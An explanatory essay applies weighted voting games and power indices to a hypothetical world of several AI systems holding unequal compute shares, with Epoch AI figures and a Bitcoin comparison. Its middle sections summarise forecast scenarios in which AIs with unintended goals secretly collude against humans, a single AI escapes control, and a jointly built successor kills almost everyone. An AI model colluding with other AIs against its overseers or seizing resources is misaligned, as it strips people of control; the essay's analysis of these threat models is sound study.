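# Measuring bargaining power among several AI systems with unequal resource shares

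## Several AI systems, unequal resources and the need for allies

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get what it wants from others by offering or refusing its cooperation. When members of a body cast unequal numbers of votes, as shareholders do, a member's power depends on which alliances need its votes to win, so the number of votes it holds can be a poor measure of its power. Game theorists have measured such power since the 1950s. The same question comes up in writing on artificial intelligence (AI) about a future in which several AI systems, or the companies and states behind them, hold unequal shares of computing power and other resources, and none can prevail alone.

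Suppose three AIs share control of some resources. A and B each have 45 percent, C has 10 percent, and any group with a majority decides what happens. No AI has a majority alone, but any two do, since A and B together have 90 percent and C has 55 percent with either of them. To a partner that cares only about reaching a majority, C is therefore worth exactly as much as A or B, although it has less than a quarter of the resources that either of them has. This would still be true if C had 2 percent and A and B had 49 percent each.

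### The terms, on one example

A *player* is anyone who can join or stay out of an alliance, here an AI. A *coalition* is any set of players. Each player's *weight* is the number of votes, or units of a resource, that it brings to a coalition, and the *quota* is the total weight a coalition needs to win. The quota and the weights make up a *weighted voting game*, written [quota; weights], so the example is [51; 45, 45, 10].

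*Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (2025) gives the standard formal definition of a weighted voting game. A function v gives a coalition T the value 1 if its members' weights add up to at least the quota, and 0 otherwise. Coalitions with value 1 are *winning* and the rest are *losing*. A coalition with 90 percent of the total weight therefore has the same value as one with 55 percent, if both meet the quota.

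A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that would lose its majority if any member left. The example has three, AB, AC and BC. All three AIs together also win, but that coalition is not minimal because any two would still have a majority if the third left.

A player is *pivotal* for a coalition if the coalition loses without it and wins once it joins. C is pivotal for A alone, since it raises the total from 45 to 55, and for B alone, but not for A and B together, who already win without it. A is likewise pivotal for B alone and for C alone, but not for the two together. Each AI is pivotal for two coalitions, so the small AI is equal to the large ones by this measure. Power indices are formulas that turn these counts into scores for games too big to work out by hand.

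Two more terms need a change of quota. A *dummy* is a player that is never pivotal, whatever its weight. A *veto player* is one without which no coalition can win. In [51; 45, 45, 10] there are none of either, but both appear once the quota goes up:

| Quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Position of C, with 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 to 55 | AB, AC, BC | Equal to A and B |
| 56 to 90 | AB | Dummy (A and B are veto players) |
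| 91 to 100 | ABC | Veto player, like A and B |

C holds 10 percent in every row. Raising the quota from 55 to 56 makes it useless, and raising it from 90 to 91 gives it a veto. (Quotas of half or less cause a different problem: at 45, A and B could each win separately, against each other. Game theorists normally set the quota above half for this reason.)

*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) applies this distinction to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund, where a few major members hold large shares of the vote and many countries hold very small ones.

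### Would there be several AIs, and would they bargain?

A *multipolar world* is one in which several AI systems, or the groups behind them, hold power and none can impose its will alone. A unipolar world has one that can, which in a voting game means that a single player reaches the quota by itself and every other player is a dummy. Scholars of international relations usually call a world with two powers bipolar. Writers on AI tend to call it multipolar as well, which obscures a difference that matters a good deal here.

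Sources disagree about how likely a multipolar outcome is. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks one is more likely because returns to intelligence diminish, physical limits constrain hardware growth, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also says such outcomes deserve more attention, but concedes that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean away from multipolarity, with either a government working closely with the AI laboratories or nationalising them, or a single AI escaping control.

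*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models the competition between two powerful AIs as a race. The first AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the second's lag plus its defence time. Suppose an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The attack is ready at 100 and the defence at 101, so the attacker wins. If both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so both survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will be quicker than defences, at least at low levels of investment, which favours a single winner, while a larger number of AIs,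 each unsure whether it is ahead, makes several survivors more likely.

If several do survive, the main reason to expect bargaining is that war destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there is normally a division that each of them would prefer to war. But they may not find it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes "bargaining failure", in which each party ends up much worse off than it would have been under an agreement, and argues that intelligence alone does not prevent this. For example, suppose one AI makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, and the other has a standing commitment to refuse offers it considers unfair, perhaps because that commitment protected it from exploitation during training. If the two have different ideas of what is fair, they fight, however intelligent they are.

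Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further and assume that no bargaining takes place. A weaker AI has little reason to make concessions to a stronger one, because it has no assurance that the stronger one won't attack afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein finds both this commitment problem and information failures especially likely between AIs and humans, the latter because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

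These are serious objections to the idea that a bargain would hold. It is still worth asking what each party could gain from one, because a party that fights gives up that gain.

### Humans as a coalition partner

*The Polarity Problem* also argues that allies could save humanity. Suppose each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome, but if many AIs survive, about ten percent of them will be on humanity's side. Even if most of the AIs are not on its side, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write, humanity "may still wield influence as part of a strategic coalition", as smaller states do in international relations.

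If the friendly AIs are C in the 45/45/10 voting game, their tenth of the resources makes them as powerful as either rival. If the other 90 percent acts as one bloc, the game becomes [51; 90, 10] and the friendly AIs are a dummy, meaning their vote never changes the outcome. The law of large numbers bears on the friendly AIs' share of resources, but their influence also depends on how divided everyone else is.

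One objection is that humans need something to offer before an AI would want them as allies. A small state brings a vote that other states have agreed to count, or a harbour they want to use. An AI seeking a majority would want humans for what they control, such as data centres, power stations and armies, and only while they control it. If two AIs can already win together, they have no need to offer humans anything.

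This is roughly what happens in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast with two endings. An American AI and a Chinese AI have different goals that their makers did not intend, and in 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. By then the humans almost always follow their AIs' advice and have almost no influence, although they own nearly everything on paper. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a public treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves its predecessors' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

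In this ending, the rival AIs merge their aims in a single successor, and Kokotajlo and colleagues never assign either of them a share of resources.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the US president arranges for the leading American company to buy most of the computing power of its five main domestic rivals. This raises the company's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20 to 50 percent, about five times as much as its Chinese competitor has. In July 2028 the Chinese AI secretly offers its American counterpart a deal. Because the American side is more powerful, its AI gets property rights to most of the resources in space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest. According to a footnote, which gives no figures, the exact allocation comes from something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to a traditional negotiation. The Chinese AI will also let the Americans overthrow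 the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of the resources.

So the split follows relative power. With two parties, that is a reasonable guess.

### What changes with a third party

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a negotiation among three AIs. Elara-3 works for the United States and its allies and has the strongest backing. Deep-2, in China, and Agent-4, which has spread to more than a dozen other countries, have allied against it. They would probably lose a war, but Deep-2 still gets 50 percent of space and Agent-4 gets 25 percent. Elara-3 accepts the remaining 25 percent on humanity's behalf because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, would rather have a small certain share than risk everything. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because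 it has more computing power and the trust of a much stronger state.

Here humans are worth including because American computing power puts Elara-3 ahead, and they get something. But the negotiation has only two sides. Elara-3 could have offered Agent-4, say, 40 percent to change partners. Agent-4 would gain 15 points, and Elara-3 would keep 60 percent instead of 25, provided the two of them could hold off Deep-2. Deep-2 would then have a strong incentive to make one of them a better offer. Nobody in the story tries this, although it is an obvious option to consider when studying coalitions. It may not have been possible, since Agent-4 and Deep-2 depend on each other and a change of partners might start the war that Elara-3 wants to avoid.

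Much of the recent theory cannot address the need for allies because it includes only two agents. Goldstein considers a war between AI and humanity, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's toy model has two developers. The basic model in *The Polarity Problem* has two AIs, and when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add more, each still attacks or defends alone.

A weighted voting game with two players is trivial. In [51; 55, 45], the first player wins alone and the second is a dummy. In [60; 55, 45], both have a veto. Shares can still matter between two parties because they affect how a fight would go, but neither party can threaten to ally with someone else. In the 45/45/10 game, C's bargaining power comes entirely from that threat. If A offers C a tenth of the gains because C brought a tenth of the resources, B can offer C a fifth and still do much better than if it were left out.

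### An analogy, with assumptions to test

Using voting theory to measure the bargaining power of AIs is an analogy, since AIs do not cast votes and nobody has set a quota for them. The analogy relies on assumptions that could easily be false.

The theory assumes that resources add up, so that AIs with 45 and 10 percent of the world's computing power are together as strong as a single AI with 55 percent. Two systems that distrust each other or can't share their work may be much weaker than that. The theory also assumes that the players stay the same, but an AI, unlike a political party, might be able to copy itself overnight. It assumes that any set of players could form a coalition, though some AIs may have goals too far apart for any deal. Finally, it assumes that a winning coalition will stay together long enough to receive its gains.

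The idea of a resource share is itself unclear. A commenter on the forum copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* complained that the scenario never explains how companies' control of resources becomes control by the AIs, and that at such scales "ownership" becomes "a funny concept". Another commenter replied that the change happens when an AI has enough military power on its side to keep others away from the resources. If that is right, the weights in the game should measure the ability to keep resources, which is harder to estimate than the number of chips.

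Laboratory experiments provide evidence on some of these questions, as do parliaments and councils, where people bargain with unequal numbers of votes. They help least in setting the quota, the share of resources a coalition needs to win, because the losing side in a parliament accepts the count. A coalition of AIs with 55 percent of the resources might have to fight the AIs that hold the other 45 percent and could lose.

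## Turning resources into votes and setting the quota

A parliament's rules specify both the weights and the quota. For AI systems, someone has to choose them, and a poor choice can determine the result in advance.

### Compute as a weight

Computing power, or *compute*, is the resource with the best public data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates how much of it the largest developers use to do research, train models and run them for customers. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e.

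Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
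| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

Suppose each developer stands in for the AI systems it runs, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of the 6,127,000 H100e that the five developers use in total. In thousands, the game is [3,064; 1,743, 1,583, 1,190, 996, 615]. In this *five-developer example*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair that can win. The next-largest pair, OpenAI and Anthropic, is 131,000 H100e short.

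The five estimates differ a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. A second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million H100e, which agrees well with the first result.

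The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows for a larger error here because OpenAI may be biased. Epoch AI's median of 1,377 megawatts, at about 865 H100e per megawatt, gives the 1.19 million H100e in the table.

Google and Meta don't publish how much compute their AI laboratories get, so Epoch AI has to guess. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, that 69 percent of this was running, and that DeepMind had 46 percent of the running compute, though any share from a third to two-thirds is plausible. For Meta's laboratory, the central guess is about half, with a range that Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval. Most of its compute is in two large sites in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which together had around 550,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's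 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Even a perfect count of the compute a developer uses could overstate how much it can contribute to a coalition. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, and diverting that half would cut off customers who help pay for the rest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on services hosted by cloud companies, where the developer may be unable to reassign the chips to other work. Epoch AI estimates that the two developers' totals could change by 10 to 25 percent depending on how one counts that capacity.

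### Owners and renters

Counting the chips each company owns gives a different game. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. Among the five, Google would have about 5 million H100e, Meta 2.3 million and SpaceXAI at most 0.6 million, with the other two close to zero. Google would hold 63 percent and win alone, which would make OpenAI a dummy even though it has the largest weight when one counts chips by use.

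But that game leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which should be included if votes are based on ownership. Epoch AI estimates that these three, Google and Meta together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google has about 35 percent of the five companies' total, so it would again need allies to meet the quota.

Use is a better measure than ownership if renters can count on keeping their chips, but ownership is better if the owner can switch them off. Deals made in 2026 give evidence for both. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in May to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days'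 notice. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, and added that SpaceX "might need it back at some point". The filing doesn't mention a 180-day lease. Musk has also written that SpaceX can reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but Fortune (2026) could not find this condition in the press release.

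If Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, moves from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and nothing else changes from December 2025, Anthropic has 1,490,000 H100e and SpaceXAI has 315,000. Anthropic can then win with OpenAI alone or with Google DeepMind alone, though with Google DeepMind the margin is only 9,000 H100e. If SpaceX takes the site back, Anthropic loses both options. SpaceX can therefore reduce Anthropic's bargaining power, with a delay of three to nine months depending on whose account of the lease is right.

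Google seems to have given up that kind of control by agreeing to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its latest chips without keeping the right to take them back. The research firm SemiAnalysis blames this for a shortage of compute for Google's own models, according to *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 台灣產經新聞網.

This assumes that companies keep their contracts. In an open conflict, a company that rents out chips might break its contract, and its staff have physical access to the chips. A coalition that expected a conflict could rely on rented chips only if their owner was also a member or at least stayed neutral.

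### Newer figures and other weights

The December 2025 ranking may already be out of date. Epoch AI's more recent data covers spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal. SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, more than twice what the whole company used in December.

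Compute is also only one possible basis for assigning votes. Here are the same two companies on several measures. The revenue figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is the two companies' combined revenue minus Anthropic's.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a percentage of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud computing bill, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
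| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | 43% |
| Compute used, December 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 68% |
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.4 gigawatts | 74% |
| Annualised revenue, summer 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | about 160% |

Power capacity and compute give similar results, partly because Epoch AI calculated one from the other. Money gives a much lower ratio for 2025 and the reverse order eight months later. Money can buy compute, but only with a delay, so revenue may be a better guide to the following year's weights than to today's.

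Model quality is harder to use. It doesn't follow compute closely. Epoch AI notes that the five developers with the most compute aren't necessarily the five with the best models. Quality also doesn't add up across companies. If two companies' models each get 80 percent of a test's questions right and fail on the same questions, the two together still get only 80 percent right. For a coalition, quality probably works better as a condition (at least one member must have a good enough model) than as a number of votes.

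### What counts as winning

A formal vote is the simple case. If states set up a council by treaty to govern AI, the treaty would state the quota.

In a contest of strength, no rule sets the quota. It is the share of resources a coalition needs to defeat, or threaten to defeat, everyone outside it. If attacks are quicker than defences, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect, 40 percent might be enough for whoever moves first, and two rival coalitions could both be strong enough to win. If defence is easier, 60 percent might be too little. There is also no sharp threshold. A coalition with 55 percent might win six times out of ten, but in a weighted voting game it must count as either winning or losing.

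Sometimes a party only wants to prevent a decision. A coalition can block one if the combined weight of everyone outside it falls short of the quota. A player that can do this alone is a veto player, as A and B each are in the 45/45/10 game at quotas above 55. At a bare majority, blocking takes about as much weight as winning, and raising the quota reduces the weight needed to block.

A percentage quota also depends on the total used. The quota of 3,064 in the five-developer example is half of the compute the five use, and Epoch AI estimates that they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. In its central scenario, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five had 38 percent. If the quota were half the world's compute, all five together would fall short. This may change. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dylan Patel* (2026), the analyst Dylan Patel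 expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. Those two could then meet the quota together.

### Bitcoin, where compute does vote

In Bitcoin, the quota comes from how the system works. Bitcoin keeps its record of payments in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by guessing numbers until one of them solves a puzzle, and a miner's chance of success is proportional to its *hash rate*, the number of guesses it makes per second. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old block has to solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, while the other miners keep extending the original chain. The network accepts the chain that took the most computing work to build. A group rewriting the chain will eventually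 catch up if it has more than half of the hash rate, and will normally fall further behind if it has less.

A majority of the computing power can pay for something, wait for delivery, and then replace the block that recorded the payment. It can also refuse to process other people's transactions. Freedom to Tinker's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) also argued that a majority could change any rule, for example by awarding itself a million new bitcoins. A commenter replied that every block must still follow the rules. The commenter's argument is stronger, because users' software checks each block and rejects invalid ones, however much computing power produced them.

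Bhattacherjee and Sarkar (2023), in *Voting Games to Model Protocol Stability and Security of Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, describe two weighted voting games with the same players and weights but different quotas. Attacking the record takes 51 percent of the hash rate, while changing the protocol by the agreed procedure typically takes support in 95 percent of the blocks mined over about two weeks.

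Hash rates are not public, so Bhattacherjee and Sarkar weight each miner by the number of blocks it produced between July 2021 and June 2022. The total was 53,831, which puts the quota for an attack at 27,454. The four largest known miners, AntPool, F2Pool, ViaBTC and Binance, produced 27,464, so together they could have attacked Bitcoin. They exceeded the quota by only ten blocks, and luck alone would change such a total by a hundred or so in a year, so this result is largely a matter of chance. But eight sets of five known miners also formed minimal winning coalitions. Unidentified miners produced about a quarter of all blocks, and if half of them had joined an attack, the three largest known miners would have been enough to reach the quota. A miner needs just over 5 percent of the total weight to prevent a change of protocol, and seven of the known miners each had that much.

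Majority attacks have caused large losses in smaller currencies, such as Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic. The post on Freedom to Tinker responded to news from June 2014 that a single Bitcoin mining pool, GHash, seemed to have more than half of the hash rate. The post considers two reasons to stay calm: stealing would destroy confidence in Bitcoin, and with it the value of whatever GHash stole, and most of GHash's computing power belonged to the many separate miners it coordinated, who could leave. The post accepts neither as a complete answer, since GHash could have used stolen coins to pay its members to stay. A commenter added that a majority could sell its bitcoins before causing a crash and buy them back cheaply afterwards.

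Another commenter said that Bitcoin's users could defend themselves without any hash rate. If a majority abused its position, users could switch to a different puzzle, which would make the majority's specialised machines useless. So even a quota derived from mathematics holds only while everyone else keeps using the system. A coalition with most of the world's AI compute would have a similar weakness, because it would still need others to supply electricity and replacement chips.

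### Do resources add up?

Hash rates add up almost perfectly. Each guess is independent, so two miners with 30 and 25 percent of the hash rate together have a 55 percent chance of being first to find a solution, even if their machines exchange no data until then.

AI compute is harder to add up. An H100e measures a chip's rated performance, and Epoch AI warns that it doesn't perfectly reflect how chips perform in practice. Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when rated compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two developers with the same number of H100e could therefore get quite different amounts of work from them.

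Coordination is also difficult. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, which is harder across companies with different hardware, and harder still if the companies are hiding their methods from each other. The difficulty is not always great. Anthropic already uses chips of three designs, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX promised to hand over the capacity of Colossus 1 within a month. But in that deal one company does all the work and the other collects rent, so it is poor evidence of how well two rivals would work together on a single system.

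The same deal shows that some resources are worth more in combination. SpaceX had spare chips, and Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. A single weighted voting game may be unable to represent this. Suppose A and B have chips but no good model, C and D have good models but no chips, and a coalition needs both. Then AC and BD succeed, while AB and CD fail. Let a, b, c and d be the four weights and q the quota. Since AC and BD succeed, a + c and b + d are each at least q, so the four weights total at least 2q. Since AB and CD fail, a + b and c + d are each less than q, so the four weights total less than 2q. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights and quota works. The usual remedy is to use two games, one for chips and one for models, and require a coalition to win both.

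Finally, if returns to intelligence diminish, as Millidge argues, doubling an AI's compute less than doubles what it can do. If the members of a coalition pool their chips to run one system, the side with more compute is still stronger, although its lead shrinks. If each member runs its own system and they combine only the results, small members contribute more than their share of compute suggests.

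To illustrate how much the conversion from compute to votes can matter, suppose a system's strength is the square root of its compute. In the five-developer example, the weights become about 41.7 for OpenAI, 39.8 for Google DeepMind, 34.5 for Anthropic, 31.6 for Meta and 24.8 for SpaceXAI, and a majority requires more than 86.2. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now lose with a combined 81.5, while Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI win with 90.9. Any three developers can win and no two can, so SpaceXAI, with a tenth of the compute, is as useful an ally as OpenAI.

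## Counting how often each AI is decisive

Most of the detail in the five developers' compute figures doesn't affect which groups can win. If each developer's weight is its compute, the quota is 3,064 (in thousands of H100e), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair that reaches it. Any three developers that include at least one of those two also win, since even the smallest such trio (Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) has 3,194. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI lose because they have only 2,801 together.

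The simpler game [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] has exactly the same winning coalitions, and no smaller whole numbers would work. Anthropic's weight can't be zero, because OpenAI and Meta lose without Anthropic and win with it. The same argument applies to Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI must weigh more than Anthropic, because Google DeepMind wins with OpenAI but loses with Anthropic. So OpenAI and Google DeepMind each need a weight of at least 2.

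These are the game's minimal integer weights. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) considers such weights a very transparent way to describe which voters can win together, but warns that a game with more than seven voters may have more than one smallest set of weights.

Anthropic therefore counts for no more than SpaceXAI in reaching a majority, although it uses nearly twice as much compute. The game has two large players, three small ones and seven minimal winning coalitions: the two large players together, or either of them with two of the three small ones. The small players are clearly weaker than the large ones, but how much weaker depends on the power index used.

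### Orderings: the Shapley–Shubik index

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time. At some point its weight reaches the quota, and the player that has just joined is pivotal. A player's score is the fraction of all possible orderings in which it is the pivotal one:

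Shapley–Shubik score of i = the sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! over all coalitions for which i is pivotal

Here n is the number of players and s is the number that joined before i. Those s players could have joined in s! orders, and the players after i can join in (n − s − 1)! orders.

Five developers can join in 120 orders. OpenAI is pivotal in 6 orders where it joins second, after Google DeepMind, in 24 where it joins third, and in 6 where it joins fourth, after all three small developers. That makes 36 out of 120, or 30 percent. SpaceXAI is pivotal only when it joins third, after one large and one small developer, which happens in 16 orders, or 13.3 percent.

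Napel argues that the order in which players join matters, even though only the final coalition wins, because the most enthusiastic players presumably join first. The pivotal player is then the least enthusiastic of those whose support is needed, so the others have to win it over with concessions.

Another version doesn't use a queue. Suppose the five developers have to agree on the length of a pause in training, and each has an ideal length that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. If we add up their votes in order from the shortest ideal length to the longest, the developer whose votes bring the total past one half is the weighted median. No other proposal can beat that developer's ideal length, because developers with a majority of the votes will always prefer it to any given shorter or longer pause. OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of being the weighted median.

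### Coalitions: the Penrose–Banzhaf index

The other widely used index is older. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published it in 1946. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), his work was then largely forgotten, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the main idea in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures.

This index ignores the order of joining and counts coalitions:

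Penrose–Banzhaf score of i = the number of coalitions for which i is pivotal / 2^(n − 1)

The denominator is the number of coalitions the other players can form, including the empty one. In the five-developer example it is 16. OpenAI is pivotal for eight of these: Google DeepMind alone, Google DeepMind with any one small developer, any two small developers, and all three small developers. SpaceXAI is pivotal for four, each with one large and one small developer. OpenAI therefore scores 50 percent and SpaceXAI 25 percent. The five developers' scores don't add up to 100 percent, so many users divide each score by the total, which gives *normalised* scores of 28.6 percent for OpenAI and 14.3 percent for SpaceXAI.

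The score before normalising is the probability that a player could reverse the outcome by changing its vote, if every player tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no. Penrose also showed that a player's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half its score. A dummy is therefore on the winning side half the time, by luck, while OpenAI would be on the winning side 75 percent of the time and SpaceXAI 62.5 percent.

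*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes a way to price a vote. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the voters. If one of them offers to sell you its vote, the most you should pay is £1 million times its score, so OpenAI's vote would be worth £500,000 and SpaceXAI's £250,000.

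Normalising loses some of this information. If three AIs have one vote each and the quota is three, each is pivotal for one of the four coalitions the other two can form, so its score is 25 percent and its normalised score is a third. If a fourth AI with one vote joins and the quota stays at three, each AI is pivotal for three of the eight coalitions the others can form, so its score is 37.5 percent and its normalised score is a quarter. The three original AIs are each decisive more often than before, but anyone looking only at normalised scores would conclude that they had lost power.

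### Minimal winning coalitions: Deegan–Packel and Holler

Both indices so far count winning coalitions that have more members than they need. For example, OpenAI is counted as decisive when it joins all three small developers, although any two of them would have been enough. Two later indices count only minimal winning coalitions, in which every member is needed to win.

John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed theirs in 1978. It rests on three assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, each is equally likely, and the members share the winnings equally. If there are m minimal winning coalitions, the formula is:

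Deegan–Packel score of i = (1/m) × the sum of 1/(size of the coalition) over the minimal winning coalitions that include i

OpenAI belongs to one minimal winning coalition with two members and three with three members, so its score is (1/2 + 3 × 1/3)/7, or 21.4 percent. SpaceXAI belongs to four minimal winning coalitions, each with three members, so its score is (4 × 1/3)/7, or 19.0 percent.

Manfred Holler's *public good index*, from 1982, treats the winnings as something that every member can enjoy in full, so there is nothing to divide:

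Holler score of i = the number of minimal winning coalitions that include i / the total of these numbers for all players

Every developer in the example belongs to four minimal winning coalitions, so each scores 4/20, or 20 percent.

| Measure | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each | Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the five's compute | 28.4% and 25.8% | 19.4%, 16.3% and 10.0% |
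| Shapley–Shubik | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Penrose–Banzhaf, normalised | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Deegan–Packel | 21.4% | 19.0% |
| Holler | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Holler's index puts SpaceXAI level with OpenAI, even though OpenAI can replace SpaceXAI in any coalition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind need nobody else, so their partnership counts only once. A large developer that works with small ones needs two of the three, and there are three ways to choose them, so these partnerships add more combinations to the count.

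In some games this even puts a smaller player ahead of a larger one. Napel's example is [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The player with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions, while each player with 15 votes belongs to three. Holler's index therefore gives the player with 20 votes 13.3 percent of the power and each player with 15 votes 20 percent. The Deegan–Packel index gives them 15 and 18.3 percent. Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf never rank a smaller player above a larger one in a weighted voting game, and here both give the player with 20 votes a fifth of the power.

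Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, notes that researchers keep proposing new indices, so users need criteria for choosing one. According to *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015), most researchers think an index should at least be *monotonic*, meaning that extra weight never lowers a player's score relative to others. Felsenthal and Machover call the failures of the Deegan–Packel index "rather grotesque pathologies", while Napel suggests that a reversed ranking may show something interesting about the game. Napel's view seems reasonable if one treats Holler's index as a count of possible partnerships, but it is a poor reason for a small AI to expect a larger share than a big one.

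(Counting minimal winning coalitions is a much older idea than either index. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, used something close to Holler's measure to argue that large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives. Felsenthal and Machover checked his case with the Penrose–Banzhaf index and found that power would have been almost exactly proportional to weight.)

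### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that much of the confusion about these indices comes from mixing up two meanings of power. The first, which they call *I-power*, is influence over whether a proposal passes, and this is what Penrose and Banzhaf measured. The second, *P-power*, is the share of a fixed prize that a player can expect if the winners divide it among themselves, which is what Shapley and Shubik had in mind.

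Suppose the five developers' AIs vote on whether to halt all training for a year. The Penrose–Banzhaf index suits this vote because a halt affects all five however they voted, and the winners have nothing to divide. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that collective decisions usually have their own consequences, which the winners can't redistribute as they like. If the AIs are instead dividing up the rights to resources in space, the Shapley–Shubik score estimates each one's average share of the prize.

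P-power requires a prize and a binding agreement that the members of a coalition make before they win. Felsenthal and Machover point out that such an agreement is impossible if nobody can check whether the others voted as promised. AIs with the commitment problem that Goldstein describes would be in a similar position. They might all have influence over the outcome even if none of them could count on a share of the prize.

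Even for prizes, Felsenthal and Machover aren't sure that the Shapley–Shubik index is right. Its formal justification comes from *axioms*, conditions that a sensible index should satisfy, and not from the story about the queue. Four of these axioms are enough to single it out:

- Players in identical positions get identical scores.
- Dummies get zero.
- The scores add up to 1.
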